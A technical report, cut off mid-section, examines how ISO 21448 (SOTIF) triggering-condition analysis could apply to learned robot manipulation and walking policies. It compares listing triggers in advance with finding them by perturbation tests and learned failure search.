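# Triggering conditions for learned robot manipulation and walking under SOTIF (ISO 21448)

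## What SOTIF asks for and how learned robot policies work

ISO 21448 is an international safety standard for road vehicles that can cause harm even when every part works as built. For example, a working camera may be unable to distinguish a pale lorry from a pale sky, and the car may drive into the lorry. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), published the first edition in June 2022 as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which engineers shorten to SOTIF. The standard asks developers to find the conditions under which a fault-free system behaves dangerously, and to show that the risk remaining after their fixes is acceptable. It covers only road vehicles, but robots that grasp, carry and walk with learned controllers pose much the same problem, and researchers have begun to apply the standard's vocabulary to machines other than cars.

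### Dangerous without a fault

ISO 26262, an older series of standards, covers functional safety, meaning the hazards that arise when electrical or electronic parts malfunction. It is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if everything worked. That assumption may not hold for a system that has to interpret its surroundings. ISO gives examples of why: the function may perceive the environment incorrectly, it may tolerate too little variation in its sensor inputs, or its decision algorithm may produce behaviour that people did not expect. ISO adds that these factors matter particularly for systems that use machine learning.

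Such a weakness is called a functional insufficiency, and there are two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the developers' requirements, such as an incomplete rule for following distance that lets a car on cruise control drive too close to the one in front. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the equipment or software can do, such as short sensor range or weak actuation. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes these as incomplete requirements and technical limitations.

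An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. (The full definition also covers a failure to prevent or detect certain kinds of misuse.) Conrad and Schildbach (2024) give a driving example in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*. A car keeps its lane and its distance automatically, using a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. This limit does not matter on a straight road. When there is a slower car ahead on a curve, however, the radar detects it late, the system brakes late, and the car runs into the one in front, even though no component has failed.

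In ISO's terms, the narrow field of view is the functional insufficiency, and the slower car on the curve is the triggering condition. The late detection is an output insufficiency, an inadequate result from one element of the system. The late braking is the hazardous behaviour because it is an action of the whole vehicle. The hazard is the potential collision, and a hazardous event occurs when that hazard is present in a scenario where it can lead to harm, here one with a car close enough to hit. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) note in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that the people involved may still prevent harm by reacting in time, for example if the driver takes over or the car in front accelerates or changes lane.

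The slower car both triggers the late detection and is what the vehicle may hit when it brakes late. Often the trigger and the source of danger are separate. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard. The trigger is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, but the harm depends on someone following too closely. A developer estimating the risk therefore needs the probability of the trigger, the probability of the dangerous surroundings, and some idea of how correlated they are.

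The radar's limit is also an insufficiency of specification if the developers never required detection on bends as tight as those on the permitted roads. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives a clearer example of a specification gap, in which an automated car passes parked vehicles while a pedestrian stands in an area hidden from its sensors. The car cannot predict what hidden pedestrians will do. The remedy is to require that the car's model of the world include occlusions, and then to include labelled occluded areas in the training data.

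Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines hazardous behaviour, although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and both insufficiencies depend on it. They propose defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. These definitions would carry over to robots fairly easily, but they keep the automotive meaning of harm, which includes injury to people but not damage to property. A robot that drops a crate would therefore behave hazardously because someone might be standing underneath, regardless of any damage to the crate.

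Falls are harder to classify. *FAITH* (2026), a method that trains a safety filter for robots, counts only the protection of people as safety, so a fall of the humanoid is not unsafe in its tests. When pushes unsettled the simulated robot, the filter gave up balance to keep the robot clear of the protected region. That is a defensible choice for a robot working at some distance from people, but it would be a poor one for a robot that might topple onto someone. Anyone who borrows the term "unsafe" first has to decide which behaviours it covers.

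### Four areas and nine clauses

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. Area 1 holds the known scenarios that are not hazardous, area 2 the known hazardous ones, area 3 the unknown hazardous ones, and area 4 the unknown ones that are not hazardous. The radar case begins in area 3. It moves to area 2 when an engineer thinks of slow cars on curves or one comes up in a test drive, and it can move to area 1 once a wider radar or a lower speed on bends has removed the danger.

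According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), developers evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios (area 2) explicitly and modify the function until their probability is acceptable. For unknown ones (area 3), they have to show by statistical testing that the risk is low enough. Areas 1 and 4 need no changes to the function, although a search for unknown dangers will also find many harmless scenarios.

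Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of each area in the square represents the number of scenarios in it, not how often they occur or how severe their outcomes are. A smaller area 3 therefore does not necessarily mean a safer system. If a team finds and fixes 900 of 1,000 hazardous scenarios, but the remaining 100 are the ones drivers meet every morning, it has not cut the risk by 90 percent. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) also found no method or metric in the standard for measuring the size of the hazardous set, only 16 suggested methods for evaluating the residual risk.

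*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's nine normative clauses, numbered 5 to 13. Developers specify the system and its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it should work (Clause 5). They identify hazards and set criteria for acceptable risk (6), then search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions (7). If the risk is too high, they modify the function and start again (8). Otherwise, they plan verification and validation (9), evaluate known scenarios (10) and unknown ones (11), and review the whole argument before release (12). After release, they monitor the system in the field (13).

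The criterion for acceptable risk can be a number. In ISO's example of emergency braking, unintended braking must be no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The benchmark is the average distance between such collisions, B = M/A, where M is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. Road traffic has statistics for both, but a developer of kitchen robots would first have to find a baseline, because there are no national records of kitchen accidents such as dropped pans.

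### What the standard covers

ISO 21448 applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and only to functions whose safety depends on situational awareness derived from complex sensors and processing algorithms. It covers driving automation from level 1 (assistance) to level 5 (full automation), the insufficiencies of machine-learned algorithms, and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching on a motorway function in a town. It also covers operation or assistance by a remote user where this can lead to hazards. It excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, cyberattacks and deliberate abuse.

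ISO does not intend the standard for existing systems with well-trusted methods of verification, such as dynamic stability control, which counters skids. Stability control is the closest thing in a car to a walking robot's balance controller. But a learned balance controller has no comparable history of trusted tests, so the reason for the exclusion does not apply to it.

SOTIF is also spreading outside the car industry. ISO has a committee draft for diggers and similar machines, *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) treats ISO 21448 as a standard for autonomous systems in general and uses language models to generate obstacle layouts that expose triggering conditions in simulation. It assigns verification to area 2 and validation to area 3. The standard's own scope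 is narrower, and nothing in it obliges robot makers to comply.

ISO is preparing a second edition of the standard. The catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) marks the first edition as due for revision, and the German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Road vehicles*, dates the start of the work to 14 October 2025. The Serbian standards institute's listing of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows that the project entered the study of a working draft, an early stage, on 3 July 2026. The listing repeats the 2022 scope word for word, so the new edition is not currently planned to cover robots either.

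### Policies that learn from demonstrations

In robotics, a policy is the function that turns observations into actions. In a learned policy, this function is a neural network, and engineers set its weights through training instead of writing rules.

The prominent type of learned policy for handling objects is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and outputs robot motions. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a VLA into a perception module, a "brain" and an action module. Encoders turn the images and words into vectors. Another small network often encodes proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joint positions, speeds and torques, the pose of its hand, and the opening and force of its gripper. The brain combines all these inputs, and in most current systems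 it is a large model already trained on images and text from the internet. The action module then produces the motor commands. Some models divide each movement into discrete steps and predict them one after another, as a language model predicts words. Others start from random noise and refine it over several passes into a smooth trajectory.

Most of the training data are demonstrations, in which people steer a robot through a task while software records the images, joint positions and commands. Training then adjusts the network until its output resembles what the demonstrator did in the same situation. This kind of training measures only that resemblance, so task success, such as whether a cup reached the shelf, affects it only through the choice of which recordings to keep.

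Many VLAs predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the policy predicts again. Chunks make the motion steadier and save computing time, but the robot does not react to new observations while it carries one out. If it executes 50 commands a second and a chunk holds 25, it moves for half a second based on a single observation. A cup that starts to slide at the beginning of that half second does not affect the commands until the end of it.

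### Policies that learn to walk in simulation

Walking policies usually come from reinforcement learning. The network controls a simulated robot, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The unfiltered policy in *FAITH* is typical. It was trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, to follow a commanded velocity and recover from pushes on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 actuated joints. The policy outputs target positions for those joints. In simulation, many copies of the robot can practise at once and falls do no damage.

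The reward must be designed carefully, because a policy can satisfy it with motions that would ruin a real machine. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) compared its own system, HUMANUP, with an earlier method that ignored torque and control limits. In simulation, both got the robot to its feet about equally often, but the earlier method scored far worse on smoothness and safety. With all the limits imposed from the start, the policy failed to learn the task, so HUMANUP learns in two stages, first to stand up and then to do so within the limits.

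A simulator is never quite right about the real floor or the real motors. The common remedy is domain randomization. For each practice run the simulator draws new values for friction, mass, delays and other properties from ranges that the engineers have chosen, and the policy has to cope with all of them. Write ξ for the drawn values and p(ξ) for the ranges. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

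E_{ξ∼p} [ total reward of π in a world with properties ξ ].

The ranges work like an ODD, though they aren't documented as one. A floor more slippery than any in p(ξ) is outside the conditions the policy trained for. The score is an average, so a robot carrying a heavy load on a wet slope may fall even when each condition is within its range, if the combination came up too rarely in training to affect the score.

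### The loop between action and observation

A robot policy works in a loop, so one error can make the next decision harder, which doesn't happen when a program labels separate photographs. The policy receives an observation o_t and outputs an action a_t = π(o_t). The action moves the robot and whatever the robot touches, changing the state of the world to s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, ξ), where f is the physics and ξ is again friction, mass and the like. The sensors then produce o_{t+1} from the new state. For example, a gripper that closes two centimetres off centre tips the cup, and the next image shows a tipped cup, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

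Cars also drive in such a loop. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that one missed detection may cause only a moment without braking, which the car can make up for by braking harder afterwards, but if the miss repeats all the way to the obstacle, the car crashes. A manipulating robot is less able to recover in this way once it has touched something.

*MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark of safety rules for robot manipulation, recorded when policies first broke a rule (for example, that an open jar must stay on the table until its lid is closed). Weak policies tended to break a rule on first contact with an object, while stronger ones got through the approach and failed later. On stacking tasks, for two fine-tuned versions of the VLAs π0 and π0.5, the median violation came 28 and 25 percent of the way from first contact to the end of the run. The pattern was the same in familiar and unfamiliar conditions,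 so it depends more on the policy than on the setting. A list of triggering conditions drawn up for one policy may therefore not apply to its successor.

### Where the categories of the car stop fitting

ISO 21448 sorts causes by a model of sensing, planning and acting. Clause 7 treats planning algorithms under one heading and sensors and actuators under another, and Clause 10 has separate verification for each of the three. This works well in the radar case, because an engineer can identify the sensor as the cause. It works less well when engineers train a single network to turn camera images into motor commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes how joint training in driving systems adjusts everything from the final output back to the first processing of the raw input, so the intermediate results serve the whole task and need not match what an engineer would call a "detected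 object" or "planned path". Many robot systems do keep some parts separate, such as a planner that reads the instruction and a controller that moves the arm. Engineers can still test the integrated system, as Clause 10 also provides, but those tests may not show whether sensing, planning or acting caused a failure.

Contact causes the other difficulty. Czarnecki and Kuwajima hold that a triggering condition must affect the system's input. For a car with a camera, they exclude road friction because it helps to decide whether late braking ends in a crash but does not alter the image. Applied to robots, this rule could exclude a slippery floor or an unexpectedly full kettle. ISO's definition is looser, requiring only that a condition initiate a system reaction. Even under the stricter rule, friction could count for a robot with proprioception, since a slipping foot changes the joint readings,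 though only once the foot is already on the slippery surface. In the notation above, friction and mass are part of f, and the policy gets information about them only through their effects. Conrad and Schildbach assume that the planner they analyse receives a friction estimate from another module every 50 milliseconds, but a learned policy often has no such input.

Definitions also differ on whether a triggering condition can be part of the machine. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) quotes a definition that includes only conditions external to the vehicle, whereas ISO's notes include tyre pressure as part of a scene. Whether a robot's worn gripper counts as a triggering condition therefore depends on the definition used.

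There are three competing views on what to do about this. The first is that developers should list the triggering conditions before deployment, working from the specification, the physics of the task and the intended workplace, much as somebody could have foreseen the slow car on the curve. The second is that they should test the policy under many different conditions and identify the triggers from its failures. *When and How Severely* (2026) did this for driving VLAs and found that their tolerance for noise differed between driving scenarios. The third is that developers should limit the harm whatever the trigger. *SHIELD* (2025) did this on a real humanoid by adding a layer that corrects the commands to a learned walking controller to keep the robot from colliding with things.

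## The case for listing triggering conditions before deployment

Developers who know how a robot works and where customers will use it can predict some of its failures. If a team trained a delivery robot only on dry floors, and the customer mops the corridor every day at noon, the team can identify the wet floor as a danger before anyone is hurt. This is the main argument for listing triggering conditions in advance. Testing without a list finds a danger only if the tests happen to include it, so a rare one may first appear in a customer's building.

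A list also gives each test a reason. A thousand successful grasps in a tidy laboratory are weak evidence that a robot can grasp wet glass. If wet glass is on the list, the tester knows what to change and what to compare the result with. An outside assessor can also check the list for missing conditions, such as the presence of pets, which would be hard to spot from a 97 percent success rate alone.

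### The methods of Clause 7

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 calls for a systematic analysis of potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions. As Putze and colleagues describe it, the analysis uses expert knowledge and can be qualitative or quantitative. The developers then have to show that the residual risk is below their acceptance criteria and that no known scenario puts particular road users at unreasonable risk. In the draft that ISO (2021) circulated for comment, an insufficiency remains "potential" until someone establishes that it can lead to hazardous behaviour, so the first output of Clause 7 is a set of hypotheses.

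ISO suggests a range of methods for producing them:

- Analysis of the ODD and use cases goes through the permitted conditions and expected tasks, and asks which of them could upset the system.
- Boundary-value analysis takes quantities such as friction or load to the ends of their permitted ranges.
- Architecture analysis looks for trouble between modules, such as two controllers that both correct the same error and start to oscillate.
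- Algorithm analysis examines the assumptions in the software and its possible outputs, including "no solution found".
- Actuator analysis asks whether the brakes or motors can deliver what the software commands.
- Field experience supplies triggers that engineers know from earlier products.
- Misuse analysis asks what people will do with the system that its maker did not intend.

An annex illustrates another method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which models the machine as a control loop and examines what happens if a command is missing, wrong or badly timed. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) applies it to an autonomous vehicle.

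ISO's draft distinguishes two kinds of misuse. Direct misuse can itself set off hazardous behaviour, as when someone opens a car door and blocks a sensor's view. Indirect misuse, such as not watching the road, leaves the driver unable to correct what the system does. Okada and Gallina object in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of External Human Interfaces* that neither kind covers people outside the vehicle, because they do not use it. This would be a serious gap for a household robot, since a child who reaches past its arm is not using it. But the gap is narrower than they suggest, because ISO's list for planning algorithms includes the behaviour of other road users, and the overview table in the published standard includes misuse by "other road participants".

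In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) analysed triggering conditions for a wheeled test robot with lidar sensors and an emergency brake. They split the function into perception, decision and actuation, and added one weather condition at a time to a simple scenario with an obstacle on a dry road. Heavy snow could shorten the lidar's range, and fog could look like an obstacle. Heavy rain could make the road slippery and cause the robot to stop too late.

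Simple arithmetic can check the rain entry. The robot travels at up to 50 km/h and takes one second to respond. Its braking formula assumes that it accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second and then brakes at 5 m/s², which gives a safe distance of about 40 metres at top speed. If rain halved the braking, the robot would need about 65 metres, but it would still not respond until the obstacle was 40 metres away. The proposed remedy is to detect rain and use a lower braking value in the formula.

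### A planner that receives correct inputs

Conrad and Schildbach give a much fuller example, an analysis of a trajectory planner for motorway driving that uses model predictive control. Every 50 milliseconds, the planner simulates the car's next six seconds with an internal model and looks for the steering and drive torque that make good progress without leaving the lane or hitting anything. The analysis assumes that the planner's inputs are correct, including the map, the list of nearby vehicles and the friction of the road, so any remaining danger must have a cause other than a perception error.

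They considered two hazards, leaving the lane and colliding, and applied most of the methods above, though not field experience, actuator analysis or misuse. They produced a table of 40 triggering conditions, many with several variants, and 14 insufficiencies. For example, German drivers have to form a lane for ambulances in a traffic jam, and the planner had no way to do this. On a stretch without a speed limit, a stationary queue might lie just beyond the planner's six-second horizon.

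The entry most relevant to robots is TC007, a sudden loss of friction from water, ice or oil. It activates FI007, the planner's inability to produce a drivable trajectory in some situations, here because its tyre model is linear. In a linear model, the sideways force on a tyre grows in proportion to the slip angle, the angle between where the wheel points and where it is going. On a real tyre, this force has a limit that depends on friction. For an axle that carries 8 kilonewtons and has the lowest tyre stiffness in the analysis, 60 kilonewtons per radian, the linear model reaches that limit at a slip angle of about 7 degrees when the friction coefficient is 0.9, and at about 1 degree when it is 0.15, the lowest value in the original ODD. Beyond that angle, the model predicts more force than the road can supply, and the car may slide out of a bend that the planner classed as safe.

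The planner has constraints to keep the tyres within the linear range, but they depend on the friction value it receives. That value is a single number for the whole drivable area over the next six seconds, or about 217 metres of road at 130 km/h. It can reflect an oil patch 100 metres ahead only through a wider tolerance. If the tolerance does not account for the patch, the friction value drops suddenly when the car gets there. That drop can also leave the planner with no collision-free trajectory (FI006).

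Each entry leads to a change in the design, a limit on the ODD, a requirement for the rest of the vehicle or a request for more analysis. For the loss of friction, Conrad and Schildbach raise the minimum temperature from −20 °C to +4 °C and propose a higher minimum friction. If friction drops sharply, the planner switches to a nonlinear tyre model. A backup planner with such a model runs on a separate computer and takes over if the main one finds no solution. For the stationary queue, they limit the speed so that the car can stop within six seconds. With a friction coefficient of 0.15, the car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s², so the limit would be about 32 km/h. Driving at 130 km/h would require a coefficient of about 0.6. Conrad and Schildbach thus found, without a test drive, that the planner could not handle all of the original ODD.

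The weak point is the requirement that another module estimate friction conservatively for the next six seconds. The temperature limit deals with ice, but oil can be on a road in any weather, and someone still has to build a sensor that recognises it in advance. The analysis leaves that work to the team that integrates the planner.

Many entries are also unconfirmed. The boundary-value analysis required simulations of extreme friction, load, wind and tyre stiffness, but there were too many combinations. Ten quantities give 1,024 combinations of extremes for every manoeuvre. Conrad and Schildbach therefore consider only pairs of extremes, which would number 180, and keep most other quantities at normal values. This could miss a danger that arises only when three quantities are extreme at once. They describe the pairs they expect to be critical as potential triggers and leave the large simulation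 study to later work.

### A bottle from a crowded shelf

The same procedure works for a robot. Suppose a four-legged robot with an arm fetches a glass bottle from a crowded shelf and carries it across a kitchen floor that may be wet. A learned policy controls both the arm and the legs. The table is this report's own illustration, and nobody has tested its entries on a real robot.

| Condition | Suspected insufficiency | Hazardous behaviour | Who could be harmed | How to test it |
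|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet patch on the floor | Training covered only higher friction | A foot slips and the robot falls | Anyone beside the robot | Walk the same route on dry, damp and wet tiles, with the robot on a tether |
| Condensation on the bottle | The policy learned its grip on dry glass | The bottle slides out of the gripper | Anyone who steps on the broken glass | Lift the same bottle dry, damp and oily |
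| Full bottle | The demonstrations used empty ones | The arm sags and drops the bottle | Anyone near the shelf | Fill the bottle in steps |
| Full bottle and wet floor together | Training rarely combined them | The robot falls as it turns | Anyone beside the robot | Test all four combinations of full or empty and wet or dry |
| Other bottles touching the target | The demonstrations used well-spaced objects | The arm pulls other bottles off the shelf | A child below the shelf | Reduce the gaps in steps to zero |
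| Clear bottle in front of a window | The camera judges distance badly through glass | The gripper knocks the bottle over | A child below the shelf | Swap in an opaque bottle, then change the light |
| Someone reaches for the same shelf | The arm finishes its action chunk before it reacts | The arm hits a hand | The person reaching | Move a padded dummy hand in at different points of the chunk |
| User asks for an open jug of hot water | The specification assumes closed containers | Water spills as the robot walks | The user or a bystander | Use cold, dyed water and measure the spill |

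Most of the rows come from the ODD and the task. The combined row comes from boundary values, the reaching-hand row from the architecture, and the hot-water row from misuse. Only the clear-bottle row describes a typical perception problem.

Conrad and Schildbach could find the linear tyre model in their planner's equations, but a trained network has no such equations. Entries in the "suspected insufficiency" column have to come from other records, such as the friction range in the simulator, the inventory of demonstrations, the length of an action chunk and the list of sensors. These records show which conditions the policy was not trained for, but not whether it fails in them, because a network may still work somewhat outside its training conditions.

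### Does a trigger have to reach the sensors?

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model) refines ISO's chain of causes, mainly by adding time. It defines a hazardous error sequence as a series of errors that an insufficiency causes in one element and that leads to hazardous behaviour. Developers can describe a class of such sequences by their size and duration, for example by the total time for which a detector misses an obstacle during an approach. They work backwards from the hazardous behaviour to the errors that would produce it, then limit how often a component may make them. For a walking robot, such a requirement might limit how long the software can overlook a slipping foot.

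STEAM also sorts a scenario's conditions by whether they affect the system's input and whether they affect the chance that hazardous behaviour leads to harm. For a car with a camera, an obstacle in the lane affects both, the obstacle's colour affects only the input, and road friction affects only the chance of harm. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore do not count friction as a triggering condition for such a car, though they keep it in their models of the scenario.

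Their rule that a trigger must affect the input makes sense for a failure to brake, which is the same on a wet road as on a dry one. TC007 also fits the rule, because the planner receives friction as a number, so it is a precedent for triggers outside perception but not for triggers outside the input. The rain in the analysis by Expósito Jiménez and colleagues is a better test of the rule. They place it under actuation because it lengthens the braking distance, and they call it a triggering condition even though the braking formula receives no information about friction.

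A legged robot is in a similar position. If wet and dry tiles look the same to its camera, the policy receives the same observation before the step and outputs the same action. Only the physics, f in the notation introduced earlier, differs, and the robot falls on wet tiles when it would not have fallen on dry ones. Friction therefore helps cause the hazardous behaviour itself.

The joint readings change once the foot slips, so the rule can still cover slips from which a better policy would have recovered. It does not cover a robot that steps onto the wet tiles too fast to recover, because the robot made the mistake before any sensor detected the water.

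For robots, a triggering condition could be defined more widely than in ISO 21448, as any condition of the scenario that makes the behaviour hazardous when everything else stays as in a stated normal case. It could change either what the policy observes or what its actions physically do. This definition excludes conditions that affect only the harm, such as a person standing next to a robot that is about to fall anyway. A combination of conditions, such as a full bottle and a wet floor, can count as one.

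Testers can also use the definition to design a comparison. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* already uses this kind of comparison for driving functions. It runs the function with and without a potential trigger, confirms the trigger if performance changes, and looks for the threshold at which the effect begins.

### From a list to a risk

A list becomes more useful when its entries have probabilities. An annex of ISO 21448 works backwards from a tolerable rate of harm to a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour. It does this by dividing by the probabilities that the surroundings are dangerous, that nobody can prevent the harm, and that the harm is severe. Putze and colleagues criticise the example for considering only one hazardous behaviour and for treating these probabilities as independent of the system. A car that prefers motorways,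 for instance, will find itself behind lorries more often. They propose starting with the trigger and adding up all the known routes to a given harm:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(H | E, B, T)

T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour, E a hazardous event (the behaviour occurs where it can hurt someone) and H the harm. The sum runs over all identified combinations of T, B and E. It is an upper bound because two combinations may occur on the same occasion, and the sum then counts the harm twice.

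Here is the calculation for two rows of the kitchen example, with invented probabilities per trip.

| Trigger | P(T) | P(B given T) | P(E given B, T) | P(H given E, B, T) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor, robot falls | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Damp bottle, robot drops it | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.00001 |

The total risk of injury is at most 0.00004 per trip, or one injury in 25,000 trips. At that rate, a thousand robots making ten trips a day would injure someone every two and a half days. The wet floor accounts for three quarters of the risk, although the robot encounters damp bottles five times as often.

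The result is sensitive to the conditional probabilities. Kitchen floors tend to get wet when people are cooking or cleaning. If someone is close to the robot in half of its falls on wet floors, instead of a tenth, the total quadruples to 0.00016. A developer who measured how often people are nearby on an average trip would miss this increase.

Knowing the trigger can also greatly reduce testing. Suppose the developers will accept one injury from falls per million trips. With the probabilities in the first row, they can tolerate one fall in 30,000 trips. ISO's example calculates the required test length as τ = −ln(1 − α)/R, where R is the tolerable rate and α the required confidence. For 95 percent confidence, the robot would have to complete about 90,000 ordinary trips without a fall. If it falls only on wet floors, the developers can wet the floor for every test, and about 1,800 trips are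 enough. The robot in the table, which falls on one wet trip in 20, would fail this test very quickly. The shorter test assumes that dry floors are safe, which needs separate evidence.

The inequality has a similar weakness because it assumes that harm arises only from identified combinations. A trigger that nobody thought of adds nothing to the sum, so the calculated risk can look low because the list is short. Omitting triggers matters most if many rare ones together account for much of the risk.

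Even people who favour structured analysis do not expect a complete list. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on a panel of engineers from the car and robot industries. The panel considered hazard analysis still highly relevant to learned systems, but thought it "not feasible" to list every scenario in advance. In the thesis *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan (2025) finds no mature method for identifying triggers systematically, even for cars. Wan proposes a structured vocabulary of scenarios, insufficiencies and manoeuvres from which software can generate candidate triggers.

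There is even less prior work on robots. A search found no published SOTIF analysis of a learned manipulator or walking robot. In the closest work, Hodge and colleagues applied Clause 7 to a learned navigation policy on a simulated robot that visits numbered tiles in a round room while avoiding obstacles. The policy was trained with obstacles of one size, but the test scenarios included some up to three times as large. Anyone could have listed this mismatch from the training records.

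Their results also show why the entries need testing. The language model that generated the scenarios described what should make each one difficult. In one of the worst scenarios, a dense cluster of obstacles near the start led to 89 collisions in 50 runs. Another placed obstacles to block the most direct routes, which sounds at least as hard, but the robot earned its highest reward there.

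## The case for finding triggering conditions by testing the policy

People often misjudge which conditions will make a trained network perform poorly. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, a Google DeepMind study, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained an arm to pick up objects from a table, using more than 3,000 demonstrations with the objects in many different places. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65 percent to about 10, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. Someone listing the arm's likely weaknesses beforehand might have included the person and left out the table's height.

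This is the strongest argument for searching for triggers by testing the policy. An engineer can list table height with a hundred other candidates, but only tests show which of them trigger failures.

### One change at a time

The simplest method is the perturbation test, in which the tester takes a task that the policy does well, changes one thing and measures how far the success rate falls. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for ten VLAs in *LIBERO-Plus*. They started from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Before any changes, the models succeeded in 76.5 to 97.6 percent of runs. The table gives the drop in percentage points for each of seven factors.

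| Factor | What changed | Average drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position and angle of the outside camera | 62 | 19 (π0-fast) | 91 (UniVLA) |
| Starting pose | Joint angles of the arm at the start | 60 | 45 (UniVLA) | 88 (π0) |
| Image noise | Blur, fog and glass distortion | 40 | 10 (π0-fast) | 70 (Nora) |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a target in a new position | 30 | 15 (π0-fast) | 61 (UniVLA) |
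| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 30 | 6 (OpenVLA-OFT, mixed training) | 72 (OpenVLA) |
| Wording | Longer or indirect instructions | 25 | 14 (OpenVLA-OFT, mixed training) | 50 (OpenVLA) |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor and table | 23 | 3 (OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera) | 65 (WorldVLA) |

The averages hide large differences between models. Moving the camera eliminated almost all of UniVLA's successes and about a fifth of π0-fast's, so a list of triggers for one model would be a poor guide to the other. Half of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA, which also skews the averages towards its results. The small drop in success when instructions were reworded is misleading, because the models largely ignored their instructions.

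Some of the results suggest why the models fail. OpenVLA-OFT, which also has a wrist camera, lost 37 points when the outside camera moved, while a version trained without the wrist camera lost 79. Fei and colleagues also tested two kinds of layout change separately and found that adding objects barely affected five of the models, but moving the target made them perform much worse. They conclude that the models had memorised where things usually are, which would also explain an arm failing when the table is slightly higher.

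The ranking of the factors depends on how much the testers varied each one. Some of the camera changes doubled the distance to the scene, which will not happen with a camera bolted to the wall. The seven factors also leave out friction and weight, so the test mostly covers what the robot sees and where things are.

One-factor tests can also miss combinations. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT with every pair of six factors (all but wording), 2,000 times per pair. If two changes acted independently, the success rate with both would be

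s₁₂ = s₁ · s₂ / s₀,

where s₀ is the rate with no change and s₁ and s₂ are the rates with one change each. The model succeeded in 97.1 percent of normal runs, 57.3 percent with a moved camera and 85.75 percent with a new background. The formula predicts about 51 percent for the two together, but the measured rate was 37.7. All 15 pairs came out below the prediction, 12 of them by a statistically significant margin. A new background cost 11 points by itself and 20 once the camera had moved, so a team that tested backgrounds only under normal conditions would underestimate the danger.

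Fei and colleagues then retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under changed conditions. Its score on their benchmark rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. Success with moved cameras rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, though the new training views differed from the test views by only 5 degrees. Success with a changed starting pose, which the new training data did not include, rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent.

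### Training a second network to look for failures

Testing every pair of six factors is feasible. Testing every combination of hundreds of colours, objects and light levels is not, and learned search tries to spend the tests where failures are likely. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) describe such a system in *RoboMD*. It works in four steps:

1. The testers run the manipulation policy under a limited set of known changes, such as new object colours or dimmer light, and label each run a success or a failure.
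2. They train an encoder that turns the image and a short description of each run into 512 numbers. The training pulls runs with the same outcome together and pushes runs with different outcomes apart.
3. A search agent, trained with PPO, moves around in this space of numbers. Whenever it proposes a point, the software looks up the nearest recorded run and counts the point as a failure if that run failed. No robot has to move.
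4. The trained agent gives each possible change a probability. The higher it is, the more likely the change is to cause a failure, and this produces the ranking.

For a failure, the agent's reward is

K / (1 + d) − 5n,

where K is a constant, d grows with the distance from the recorded runs, and n counts how often the agent has just repeated the same proposal. The first term discourages guesses far from any evidence, and the second stops the agent from proposing one known failure for ever. Successes earn a negative reward. If the testers already have a fixed list of changes, there is a simpler version in which the agent applies them one after another (a black table, then half the light, then a different table size) until the policy fails.

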